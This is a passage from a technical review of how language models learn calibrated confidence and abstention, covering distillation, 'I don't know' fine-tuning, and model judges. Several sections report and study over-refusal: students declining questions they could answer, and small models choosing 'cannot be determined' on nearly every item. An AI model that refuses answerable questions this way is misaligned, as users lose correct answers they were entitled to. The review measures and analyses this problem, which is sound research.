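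However, soft labels preserve the teacher's uncertainty, not the student's. On-policy distillation already uses soft labels at every token, and they don't prevent the problem. A teacher that has seen the solution gives nearly all its probability to one continuation, so its soft labels are almost the same as hard labels. A student that has only a 20% chance of getting the date right needs a label that reflects that chance, even if the teacher is certain.

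Varying the number of attempts in Zhang and colleagues' repair allows a more direct comparison. With one attempt, the confidence target is a hard label, either 0 or 1, while with eight it can take nine values. The student remained overconfident with one to four attempts. Eight worked well, and more added little. Accuracy hardly changed.

In principle, hard confidence labels needn't introduce a bias, since a student with a 60% success rate would get a target of 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. The trouble probably arises because confidence is written as text. The student learns that "1.0" is the most likely text, and its training data rarely or never includes "0.6". Soft labels provide intermediate numbers to copy, but they are noisy. With eight attempts and a true success rate of 60%, the measured rate is typically off by about 17 points.

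### Which confidence the student inherits

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found that the most accurate confidence labels did not produce the best-calibrated student, which suggests that noise is not the main problem. They had Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions, giving its reasoning and a confidence for each answer. They then replaced the stated confidence with different labels and fine-tuned the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the results. One label was the success rate over 20 attempts. Another was the share of attempts that gave the same answer, right or wrong. A third came from a probe that read the model's internal activity just before it answered.

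| Confidence label in the training data | Calibration error on trivia | Average error on three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Model's own stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.522 |
| Success rate | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| Agreement between attempts | 0.063 | 0.236 |
| Probe, for each answer | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| Probe, averaged over each question's attempts | 0.012 | 0.099 |

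The trained models were about equally accurate, so the labels mainly changed their stated confidence. A student trained on the model's stated confidence inherited nearly all of its overconfidence. On the 13.4% of questions where agreement between attempts was far lower than the probe's estimate, agreement understated the model's accuracy by 38 points. The student trained on agreement inherited this fault and stated too little confidence on the same kind of question.

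The probe's advantage is odd because the success rate better estimated how often the model was right. In a similar experiment with multiple-choice questions, the typical error was about 7 points for the success rate and 26 for the probe, yet the probe again produced the better-calibrated student. To find out why, Xi and colleagues mixed the two labels. When they combined the success rate's ranking of the training examples with the probe's less extreme values, the error on the other three tests stayed at about 0.23. When they combined the probe's ranking with the success rate's values, it fell to 0.145.

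The ranking therefore accounts for most of the benefit. Xi and colleagues suggest that the student can learn the probe's ranking because it reflects information the model carries internally. In their explanation, the success rate also varies for reasons that this information doesn't reflect, and the student can only memorise those differences question by question. This fits their finding that students matched the probe's ranking more closely during training, but they don't test it directly.

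These results don't show that Zhang and colleagues chose the wrong label. They measured their student's success rate repeatedly as it trained, whereas Xi and colleagues measured only once, using the model that wrote the data. The tasks also differed, and neither team compared the two methods directly. A probe also requires access to the model's internal activity. On a set of maths problems, the trivia probe still tended to rank right answers above wrong ones, but its probabilities were no longer reliable.

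Qwen3-14B's confidence in its consistent mistakes remained high with every source of labels Xi and colleagues used. When the model chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question regardless of the order of the options, its average confidence stayed between 65% and 89%. A better-informed teacher could correct such a mistake in the training data, but the student would still need a way to recognise mistakes the teacher never covered.

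## Putting "I don't know" back into the training data

Li, Tang and Yang suggest in *Know the Unknown* that models struggle to admit gaps in their knowledge partly because instruction datasets emphasize producing answers. The obvious remedy is to add abstentions to the data. But a teacher's abstentions only cover questions the teacher can't answer, and a smaller student also can't answer many questions that the teacher can. The standard method therefore starts from the student's own mistakes.

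The developer takes questions with known answers and has the student answer each one several times, often ten. A program or another model grades the attempts, which gives a success rate for each question. If the rate reaches a chosen cutoff, the developer assumes the student knows the answer and keeps a correct answer as the training target. Otherwise, the developer changes the target to "I don't know". Fine-tuning on both groups should teach the student to tell them apart.

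### Where to put the cutoff

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the student each question only once. In their main version, the training text keeps the correct answer and adds "I am sure" if the student got it right or "I am unsure" if it didn't. The student learns to flag doubtful answers, and someone has to decide later which ones to withhold. It also still trains on facts it hadn't already learned. Gekhman and colleagues found this harmful after many passes through the data, but R-Tuning makes only one. A variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty, and some later papers call that variant R-Tuning.

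R-Tuning helped large models more than small ones. The main measure was average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a model with 13 billion parameters scored 68.9 with R-Tuning and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the scores were 25.0 and 24.2. Ordinary fine-tuning did better in two of the twelve comparisons.

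Another variant decides what is uncertain without an answer key. The student answers ten times, and the developer measures how scattered the answers are by their entropy,

u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where p(a) is the share of attempts that gave answer a. The half of the questions with the highest u get "I am unsure". Suppose 3 of 10 attempts are right. If the other seven all give the same wrong answer, u is 0.61, and if they give seven different ones, it is 1.97. So this variant teaches doubt about scattered guesses more readily than about a consistent mistake.

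Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, introduced an explicit cutoff and trained Llama 2 chat models on 8,000 trivia questions. They tried several ways of turning the success rate into a training target. These methods differ greatly in how they treat a question that the model gets right in 3 of 10 attempts.

| Method | Training target |
|---|---|
| Cutoff of 10% | One of the three right answers |
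| Cutoff of 50% | "I don't know" |
| Cutoff of 10%, with stated confidence | "I'm about 30% confident", then a right answer |
| One example per attempt | Three right answers and seven copies of "I don't know" |

Suppose a student learns these targets perfectly and is then asked 1,000 questions of this kind, with a 30% chance of getting each one right. With the 10% cutoff, it gives 300 right answers and 700 wrong ones. With the 50% cutoff, it declines all 1,000. A developer who picks a cutoff is also choosing a penalty for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, a 50% cutoff corresponds to a penalty of 1 point and a 10% cutoff to one-ninth of a point. At 30% confidence, guessing raises the expected score only if the penalty is less than about 0.43 points.

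Ten attempts also measure the success rate only roughly. If a model's true success rate on a question is 30%, it still has about a 15% chance of answering correctly five or more times out of ten, which would make the question "known" even under the 50% cutoff. R-Tuning asks only once, so it would mark the same question as known 30% of the time.

To check for excessive caution, Yang and colleagues compare each model's answers before and after training. Their prudence score P is the share of questions the model declines among those it couldn't answer before and still doesn't get right. Their over-conservativeness score O is the share it declines among those it used to get right. The two combine into

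honesty = ½(P + 1 − O).

A model that declines everything has P = 1 and O = 1, and one that never declines has P = 0 and O = 0, so both score one half.

In 2024, Meta and Microsoft described versions of the recipe in their technical reports on Llama 3 and phi-4. Meta had Llama 3 write questions about passages from its own training text, answer them several times, and grade the answers against the passages. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Meta had Llama 3 write a refusal and added it to the training data. Microsoft sampled phi-4's answers to trivia questions, then trained it on the correct answer where it was usually right and on a refusal where it was usually wrong. Microsoft also trained it to refuse invented questions that had no answer. According to the phi-4 report, the finished model scored lower on SimpleQA than the model before this training, but hallucinated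 much less.

### Right answers lost

The recipe's main side effect is over-refusal, where the student also declines questions it could have answered. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) measures how often a model either answers a question it knows or declines one it doesn't. The rate was 66.9% with a prompt that allowed "I don't know" and 74.8% after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model answered fewer of the questions it knew. Preference training recovered some of those answers but reduced correct abstentions. One version of the method lets a user change the cutoff without retraining, so the same penalty doesn't have to apply to everyone.

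Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025) report a larger loss in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*. After the standard recipe, accuracy fell from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions, which come from search engine users, so the model lost more than a third of its right answers on both. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar change in models that answer questions about images. Training made these models more likely to refuse even when they had mastered the fact, though they were still more likely to refuse when the fact was unknown to them.

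Zhu and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that the student represents some questions almost identically, but they get opposite targets. In their example, the student correctly names the city O'Hare airport is in but gets the question about Chicago Rockford airport wrong, so the first target is a city and the second is "I don't know". The second cause is that the student changes during training. After a short round of fine-tuning on questions it already answered well, Llama 3 8B improved on 69% of the exam questions where it had given the right answer a probability below one half. Many of those improvements may have been too small to matter, but some "I don't know" labels must have been out of date before the main training began.

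Their remedy is to drop the "unknown" questions on which the short round helped, and to prefer those on which the student's answers vary most. But when a student gives the same wrong answer every time, its answers don't vary, so the training data will seldom include "I don't know" for the questions it gets wrong most confidently.

In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) remove the ambiguous questions by training a probe on the model's internal activity to predict whether the model will answer correctly. They then fine-tune only on the quarter of questions where the probe's predictions are most confident. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, this gave a score of 77.6 on a measure that combines answering known questions with declining unknown ones. Training on the quarter where the predictions are least confident gave 73.2. A simpler filter keeps only questions with all ten attempts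 right or all ten wrong, so it would drop the question with 3 of 10 right. It gave 76.2, so most of the benefit is available without a probe.

Filtering doesn't always reduce over-refusal. In a test with supplied passages, the untrained model got 71.2% of questions right and 28.8% wrong. With a probe that read only the question, training on all the data gave 67.3% right and 13.0% wrong, while training on the filtered data gave 51.5% right and 9.2% wrong. The filter lost about four right answers for each error it removed. When the probe also read the model's answer, filtering improved both figures slightly. An and colleagues also varied the share of answered questions in the training data and found that accuracy and hallucination rose and fell together. They conclude that this kind of fine-tuning can't eliminate hallucination and over-abstention at once.

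A different approach leaves refusals out of the added data. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* that models can overfit to refusal examples, learning to recognise similar questions instead of their own unreliable reasoning. They first trained models on 70,352 comparisons of two written solutions, labelled by a stronger model that could also call both good or both bad. After the usual mathematics training, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 5.6 points higher on abstention and 2.2 points higher on mathematics than one trained without the comparisons. Both gains are modest, but the method avoids the loss of correct answers that usually comes with more abstention.

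### Choosing "cannot be determined" every time

Adding abstentions can fail more completely when the format offers "unknown" as a choice. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) studied small student models with 135 million to 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 51,760 prompts with answers from larger teachers. Rath compared each student with the same model before training and, in most cases, with a control trained on the same prompts but different answers. The control's answers came from the Alpaca dataset. Rath calls them human-written, but an OpenAI model originally wrote them, so the control also learned from synthetic data.

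The main test was BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark of social bias. Half of its questions can't be answered from the text, so the right choice is "unknown". For example, a question might ask which of two people, one older and one younger, is forgetful, without any evidence about either. The other half add the missing evidence. The teachers' answers to the training prompts contained almost no refusals. Rath tried to fix this for one student, SmolLM2-1.7B, by mixing BBQ questions with "unknown" as the answer into its training data.

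Rath then gave the student 2,376 school science questions, all of which have an answer. The table shows how it did with and without an extra option, "Cannot be determined".

| Training of SmolLM2-1.7B | Right, no extra option | Right, with extra option | Chose the extra option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 14% |
| Control | 76% | 76% | 3% |
| 1% refusal examples | 77% | 34% | 63% |
| 2% refusal examples | 68% | 13% | 85% |
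| 5% refusal examples | 76% | 15% | 85% |
| 7% refusal examples | 75% | 4% | 95% |
| 5% matched pairs | 75% | 55% | 36% |

Rath calls this option capture. The student retained its science knowledge, since it answered about as well as before when the extra option was absent (slightly worse with 2% refusal examples). "Unknown" was the right choice in every added example, so always choosing it fitted them perfectly.

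The matched pairs should have discouraged the student from always choosing "unknown", which would be wrong half the time. Each pair put an unanswerable question beside a version with the missing evidence and its correct answer. The student took the extra option less often on science questions, but on BBQ it still got only 5.5% of a set of answerable questions right, compared with 55.4% for the control.

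This is strong evidence against adding refusals without checking what else the student learns, but weaker evidence against the standard recipe. Rath's examples were unrelated to what the student knew, and Rath trained only one small model on them, in most cases only once. The standard recipe also includes many answered questions in the same format as the unanswered ones, which should help. However, the pairs show that a small model may not learn the distinction even from closely matched examples.

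Some models overuse the "I don't know" option even without refusal examples. SmolLM2-360M chose it on 93% of a harder set of science questions before any further training. In Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters), the control training alone raised the rate from 3.5% to 20.1%. A high rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the same model's rate before training.

Option capture resembles the learned caution of the Mechanical Turk workers more closely than it resembles satisficing. As with satisficing, the answer may appear once the "I don't know" option is removed. But SmolLM2 saves no effort by choosing one letter over another, and it has no reason to choose "I don't know" more often late in a test, as tired respondents do. The comparison with the workers is also loose, because new wording got answers from many of them, while a different prompt changed how often Rath's students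 took the option but didn't remove the habit.

### Repairs and their costs

Before judging a repair, a developer needs to know how much a model's refusals vary by chance. Rath ran the untrained models on BBQ several times, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. For SmolLM2-1.7B, 14.5% of the refusals in one run became stereotyped answers in another. The figure was 27% for OLMo-2-1B but under 1% for Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3.5-mini. If 14% of SmolLM2's refusals became stereotyped answers after distillation, that would therefore be no more than random variation, while the same result for Gemma would be a serious change.

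After distillation, Gemma-2-2B still lost 5.8 to 8.0 percentage points more refusals than chance would explain, compared with 3.0 to 6.4 for the control. SmolLM2-1.7B, when distilled from Mistral-7B, lost about as many refusals as the untrained model did when it was rerun.

Rath tried several repairs on SmolLM2-1.7B. One used far fewer matched pairs, as few as 52 examples (0.1% of the data). Another kept the 5% share but varied the format, with some refusals in free text and some with the options shuffled. "Self-replay" mixed in the original model's answers, and "anchoring" penalised the student for moving away from the original model's probabilities. Preference training rewarded "unknown" over a guess on unanswerable questions and the correct letter on answerable ones. The table gives one run of each, and its last column shows the share of the original model's refusals that became stereotyped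 answers.

| Training | Chose the unneeded option (science) | Right on answerable BBQ questions | Refusals turned into stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, run again | 7% | 55% | 14.5% |
| Control | 6% | 57% | 8.5% |
| Matched pairs, 0.1% | 16% | 50% | 0.7% |
| Matched pairs, 0.5% | 39% | 54% | 6.1% |
| Mixed formats, 5% | 5% | 52% | 11.8% |
| Self-replay, 0.5% | 3% | 59% | 26% |
| Anchoring | 5% | 58% | 27% |
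| Preference training | 87% | 22% | 0% |

None of the repairs succeeds on all three measures. The smallest dose of pairs keeps nearly all the refusals, but it lowers accuracy by 7 points compared with the control and more than doubles the use of the unneeded option. Mixed formats prevent capture but lower accuracy by 5 points. Self-replay and anchoring maintain accuracy but lose more refusals than a rerun does, although this difference is less clear in some of their other runs. Preference training produces another model that nearly always chooses "unknown".

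SmolLM2-1.7B is also a poor model for testing whether a repair preserves refusals. Before training, it declined only 5% of the unanswerable questions, usually in one of five runs, so there was little stable behaviour to preserve. A test on Gemma-2-2B, which declines 77% of these questions consistently, would be more informative.

The results also provide little evidence about replies without a list of options. When Rath had two distilled versions of SmolLM2 answer BBQ in free text, they were no more likely to give stereotyped answers to the questions on which they had stopped choosing "unknown" than to other questions. Rath's pairs and the free-text recipes may therefore train different habits, and a developer who needs both habits would have to test each one.

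### Training on one example

Li and Gu's payphone experiment, AbstentionOPSD, produced far more abstention for each right answer lost. It used on-policy distillation, with a frozen copy of the model as the teacher. The student saw only the payphone problem and wrote 32 attempts at each of ten steps. The teacher also saw the two-sentence instruction about when to abstain, but it didn't see a solution, so the student wasn't copying confidence that depended on information it didn't have.

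On the test questions, Qwen3-4B gained about 158 correct abstentions and lost about 12 right answers. It wrongly abstained on 3.2% of the answerable questions, up from none. When its reasoning identified a missing premise, it still made up an answer 4.5% of the time, about a tenth as often as before.

Training on one problem worked about as well as training on 672 unanswerable ones (86.6% against 86.0% overall) and better than training on a mixture of 1,120 answerable and unanswerable ones (82.8%). Li and Gu attribute this to the student and the frozen copy already agreeing on answerable problems, so those problems contribute little to training. The smallest model they tried, Qwen3-1.7B, reached 80.4% after four steps and then fell to 73.1%, below what the instruction alone achieved, because it became too cautious.

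The choice of example matters, but the example needn't involve mathematics. Five short descriptions of situations with missing information, none containing a number, gave an average of 80.7%. A request to answer "a general question", with no question attached, gave 83.2%. But two complicated puzzles on which the instruction barely changed the frozen copy's behaviour left the student near its original 66.9%. The single example makes permanent a response that the instruction could already produce, so it would not work for a model that ignored the instruction.

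This helps explain why the downside was so much smaller than in Zhu and colleagues' trivia experiments. Unlike the payphone problem, a trivia question looks complete whether or not the student model can recall the answer. Li and Gu found that longer training gradually increased wrongful abstention on graduate-level science questions, where a model's lack of knowledge can look like missing information in the question.

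### Whether the ability to detect ignorance survives

Li and Gu's probes could separate answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that turn such information into a decision. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions with no definite answer, passages that lack the answer, and multi-step problems with a supporting document removed. Just before the model writes its first word, they compute

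Δ = (highest score of any word that begins an answer) − (highest score of any word that begins an abstention).

A Δ of zero or more predicts that the model will answer. The sign of Δ matched what the model did 97.6% of the time. Δ also tended to be lower on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and it separated the two with an average score of 0.811, where 0.5 is chance. But it was at or above zero on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

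To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward layer, the two main kinds of component in these models. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first under pressure to open and then under pressure to close. They call the components whose gates resisted the pressure the commit-abstain circuit, which typically makes up about 5% of the total. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining, which often fail to reverse the decision.

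Strengthening the abstaining components by up to three times cut wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. So turning up abstention only moved errors from one kind to the other, much as a different cutoff does. (These models were already declining answerable questions about as often as they answered unanswerable ones, which the paper's account of overcommitment tends to obscure.)

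A small network given the circuit's activity as input chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own decisions, and wrongly abstained on only 12.7% of answerable questions. The same network given the activity of randomly chosen components brought almost no improvement. The circuit-based network also beat the models' own decisions on two sets of questions it hadn't trained on, so it wasn't just recognising features of the original datasets. The models therefore contained information about answerability that they didn't use in their final decisions.

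Neither experiment shows that this information survived training that suppressed abstention, because neither measured the same model before that training. Qwen3-4B may have been better at detecting missing premises before it learned to reason, and the ten models may also have lost some of their ability. Li and Gu's result shows only that much of the ability remained afterwards. Rath measured the students before and after, which gives clearer evidence that a suppressed ability can survive, but that ability was answering questions.

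Both experiments also concern unanswerable questions, and Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable ones. Detecting that a model lacks a fact may be harder than detecting that a question has no answer. On TriviaQA, An and colleagues' probe scored below 0.6, barely better than chance, on the tenth of questions closest to its dividing line. The model may have had almost no usable signal of its own ignorance on those questions, so training would have had little to suppress.

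## Models as judges that must always pick a side

A student that has learned to say "I don't know" can lose the habit if the next stage of training penalizes it. At that stage a judge, now often another model, scores or compares the student's answers. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe models labelling new datasets, refining old ones and grading other models, all work that people used to do. Most judges can't abstain either, so a pipeline can force both the student's answers and the judge's verdicts.

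### From verdicts to rewards

In pairwise judging, the judge sees a prompt with two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. A judge can instead score each answer separately, but the scores depend on the scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. After rescaling, each model's scores on the three scales agreed well for fairly objective tasks, but much less for summaries and open-ended replies. The models' scores were closest to those of twelve graduate students on the 0–5 scale and furthest from them on the 0–10 scale.

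Comparisons avoid the choice of scale, but they aren't stable either. Li and colleagues cite research in which leading judge models had inconsistent preferences in about a quarter of difficult cases.

Developers usually train a reward model on the verdicts. This is a network that gives each answer a number, which then serves as the student's reward. If d is A's number minus B's, the standard formula for the chance that A wins is

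P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

The label q is 1 if the judge chose A and 0 if it chose B. Training minimises

−q log P − (1 − q) log(1 − P),

which pushes d up or down in proportion to q − P. Suppose the reward model rates two answers equally, so that P = 0.5. A verdict for A then pushes d up with a strength of 0.5, whether the judge was certain or had no idea.

A soft label lets q take values between 0 and 1, and q = 0.5 records a tie. A tie has no effect if the reward model already rates the two answers equally. If the model favors A with P = 0.88, a tie pulls P back toward 0.5 with a strength of 0.88 − 0.5 = 0.38. Dropping the pair would lose this correction.

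Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs. On 700 of them one answer is clearly better, and the judge is right 95% of the time. On the other 300, its picks are no better than chance.

| Treatment of the 300 hard pairs | Pairs in the data | Definite verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Share of verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | 1,000 | 1,000 | 185 | 18.5% |
| Dropped | 700 | 700 | 35 | 5% |
| Labelled 0.5 | 1,000 | 700 | 35 | 5% |

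Dropping the hard pairs reduces coverage to 70%. The soft label keeps them without claiming to know which answer is better.

If the judge picks at random when it can't decide, the 18.5% error rate overstates the harm from forced verdicts. Over many similar pairs, the ones and zeros average 0.5, so the reward model gets the same training signal on average as it would from ties, but with more noise. The harm is greater when the judge's guesses follow a pattern. Suppose it picks the longer answer whenever it can't decide, and length is unrelated to quality. It is still wrong on 185 pairs, but the longer answer now wins all 300 hard pairs and about half of the clear ones, or 65% of the total. The reward model learns to favor longer answers, and the student learns to write them.

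Li and colleagues review research that found model judges tend to favor longer answers, put fluent style ahead of accuracy and give high scores to text they wrote themselves. An error rate doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes come from these habits or from random guessing.

### Soft labels in Constitutional AI

Anthropic used soft labels in an early project to train an assistant on another model's preferences. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues showed a model two replies, "A" and "B", and asked which better followed a written principle, such as avoiding harm. They then trained a preference model on the probabilities the model gave to each answer. This worked better than rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1.

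In "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", the judge became almost certain of nearly every verdict when it reasoned step by step first, so the paper limited these labels to between 40% and 60%. To match a 99% label, the reward model must score the two responses ln 99, or about 4.6, apart, while a 60% label requires a difference of only about 0.4. The limit curbs overconfidence, but it also discards most of the information about which pairs were clear, because a pair on which the judge was 65% sure gets the same label as one on which it was 99% sure.

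### When both answers are defensible

A judge may be unsure because it lacks information, or because the question has more than one reasonable answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) calls a rating task indeterminate when an item can have several correct ratings. Developers normally check a judge by comparing its ratings with people's. If the judge and a person must each choose a single rating for such an item, they can disagree without either being wrong.

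An invented example shows how this can lead a developer to choose the worse judge. Two judges rate 200 replies as acceptable or harmful. On the 100 clear cases, the first judge is right 80 times and the second 95 times. The other 100 could reasonably go either way. People who have to choose call 80 of them acceptable. The first judge calls all of them acceptable, and the second calls all of them harmful.

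| Rating method for people | First judge agrees | Second judge agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose one rating | 80% | 57.5% |
| May mark both as defensible | 90% | 97.5% |

With forced ratings, the developer would pick the first judge, which makes four times as many real mistakes as the second. Guerdan and colleagues report that indeterminacy affects which judge people choose during validation and what they conclude about the models it grades.

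Merging several people's ratings by majority vote also hides their disagreement. Calderon and colleagues propose a test that preserves it. The test leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the rest. If three of the other four people chose A, choosing A earns 0.75 and choosing B earns 0.25, so siding with a minority still earns partial credit. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after an allowance for the higher cost of human work. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models they tried passed.

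However, passing the test is a result for the whole dataset. A model can match a typical annotator while guessing on the same hard items that people do, and the test doesn't identify those items.

### Judges that pass a case on

*Trust or Escalate* (2024), by Jung, Brahman and Choi, lets the judge decline to judge individual pairs. A cheap model judges first, and the pipeline accepts the verdict only if the model's confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise a stronger model judges the pair, and if no model is confident enough, the pair gets no verdict. To measure confidence, the method simulates several annotators by showing the model different examples of human preferences, then checks how often the resulting verdicts agree.

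Jung and colleagues set each threshold using pairs that people have already judged. The developer chooses a minimum rate of agreement with people, and the method finds a threshold that meets it with high probability. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement, the method guaranteed more than 80% while judging nearly 80% of the pairs. The guarantee holds only for new pairs that resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

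The method depends on the judge being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. If the judge in the earlier example declined 30% of the pairs at random, 18.5% of its remaining verdicts would still be wrong. If it instead declined 60% of the hard pairs and 17% of the clear ones, also about 30% in total, it would keep 581 clear pairs with 29 errors and 120 hard pairs with 60 errors. Its error rate would then be about 13%, compared with 5% if it declined all the hard pairs and none of the clear ones.

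A judge can agree closely with people and still be wrong. If people share a bias, the judge can copy it with high confidence, and those verdicts will pass the threshold.

### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

Knowing how confident a judge is matters most when nobody can look up the answer, as with research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, four per question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

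The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the researchers in the other discussion pair. Guessing would give 50%.

| Stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before the discussion, filtering by confidence barely helped, because agreement was only slightly higher when confidence was strong than when it was weak. After the discussion, filtering seemed to work, but it kept only about a fifth of the comparisons. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, and the rise from 53% to 68% that Baig and colleagues emphasise combines the effects of discussing and filtering. The difference between 59% and 68% could also be due to chance, since there were only 65 strong-confidence comparisons after the discussion.

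Recordings of the discussions show that 17% of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, a mistake that discussion can fix. But 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. In those cases, neither researcher is necessarily wrong, and a label of 0.5 may be more accurate than either verdict.

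For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time. If two researchers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, 77% agreement means each is right about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77. On that assumption, a perfect judge would match only about 87% of the labels.

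The filter makes the labels more trustworthy, but it removes the pairs on which a judge should be most likely to abstain. TASTE therefore can't be used to test whether a model can identify pairs that experts disagree on.

Baig and colleagues tested nineteen models. Each model gave a probability that one proposal was better, and the researchers averaged this over both orders of the proposals, with and without the original question. They counted an average above 50% as a preference for that proposal and gave half credit for exactly 50%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. A judge that always answered 50% would have scored 50%, and seven of the nineteen models scored below that.

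Fable 5's lead is weak evidence of skill on its own. If nineteen people tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs, the chance that at least one would score 60% or more is about even. But Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, and according to the summary of *TASTE*, it got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If the 60% and 69% come from the same set-up, it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right.

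The instructions told models judging pairs of proposals not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. When both proposals in a pair shared a question, 42% of the models' written justifications still relied on this, compared with 5% for the other pairs. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. The sample is tiny, but a reward model trained on such judgments could learn to reward answering the question over good research.

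Newer models weren't clearly better than older ones. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%.

The order of the proposals also shifted the models' verdict probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Suppose a judge gives a proposal a 60% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. A pipeline that shows the pair once and forces a verdict records a win for whichever proposal came first. Showing both orders and averaging gives a tie at 50%. This requires one extra call per pair and catches verdicts that depend only on position, but it can't catch a preference for length or for answering the question, since these don't change with the order.

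Fable 5 declined to answer some of the queries in this test, and Baig and colleagues replaced each refusal with a verdict. They used Fable 5's answer for the reverse order if there was one, then its answer at a lower reasoning effort, and otherwise Claude Opus 4.8's answer. This affected only 9 of 184 results, so it hardly changes the score. But if a pipeline filled in training labels the same way, the labels would not show that the model had refused.

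The comparison with people also needs care. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers had discussed their verdicts and the models hadn't. The researchers' agreement exceeded chance only after they talked. According to the reply, it might indeed be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers did after a discussion. Another reader thought neither side had enough time or information, and estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal.

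Baig and colleagues' headline scores also don't show whether the models were right more often when they were more confident, which a developer would need to know before letting them abstain. This would be hard to measure with 92 pairs anyway, because the most confident fifth is only 18 pairs. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. Its size would allow a better test, though reviewers' scores are also opinions.

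### Marked down for doubt

A judge's own confidence is one problem, and another is that its training may have taught it to prefer confident answers to cautious ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found a bias against text that expressed uncertainty in human preference data that developers use to train models. A reward model that accurately predicted those preferences would have the same bias.

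In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested how models used as judges respond to phrases of certainty or doubt in an answer. Both the phrases and the correctness of the answer affected every judge they tested, including GPT-4o. The judges tended to mark down answers with either kind of phrase, but they penalized phrases of doubt more. Newer judges may behave differently.

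A judge can reasonably mark down doubt when two answers are both right, since a user may prefer the one without "I'm not sure, but". If both are wrong, the doubtful one is better because it warns the user. A judge that marks down doubt in both cases removes the incentive to give that warning. These tests also concern doubt attached to an answer, so they are less direct evidence about replies that give no answer.

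Choosing between "I don't know" and a guess is harder because the judge may be unable to verify the guess. The better choice also depends on the penalty for errors. An instruction to pick the "more helpful" answer doesn't specify a penalty, and a judge following it can easily rate any plausible answer as more helpful than "I don't know".

Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal a judge's bias against abstentions. If an abstention should win in only 20 of 1,000 test pairs, a judge that gets all 20 wrong loses just 2 percentage points of accuracy. Passing uncertain pairs to people doesn't help if the judge is confident in its biased verdicts, or if the people share the bias.

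### From one student to the next

A small bias can grow when each student becomes the teacher of the next. Suppose a model abstains on a share a of the questions it can't answer and guesses on the rest. The pipeline samples two replies to each question, has a judge choose the better one, and trains the next model on the winners. If the judge prefers an abstention to a guess with probability w, and breaks ties between two replies of the same kind at random, the share of abstentions in the new data is

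a² + 2a(1 − a)w.

The first term covers pairs in which both replies are abstentions, and the second covers pairs with one of each. The change from one model to the next is therefore

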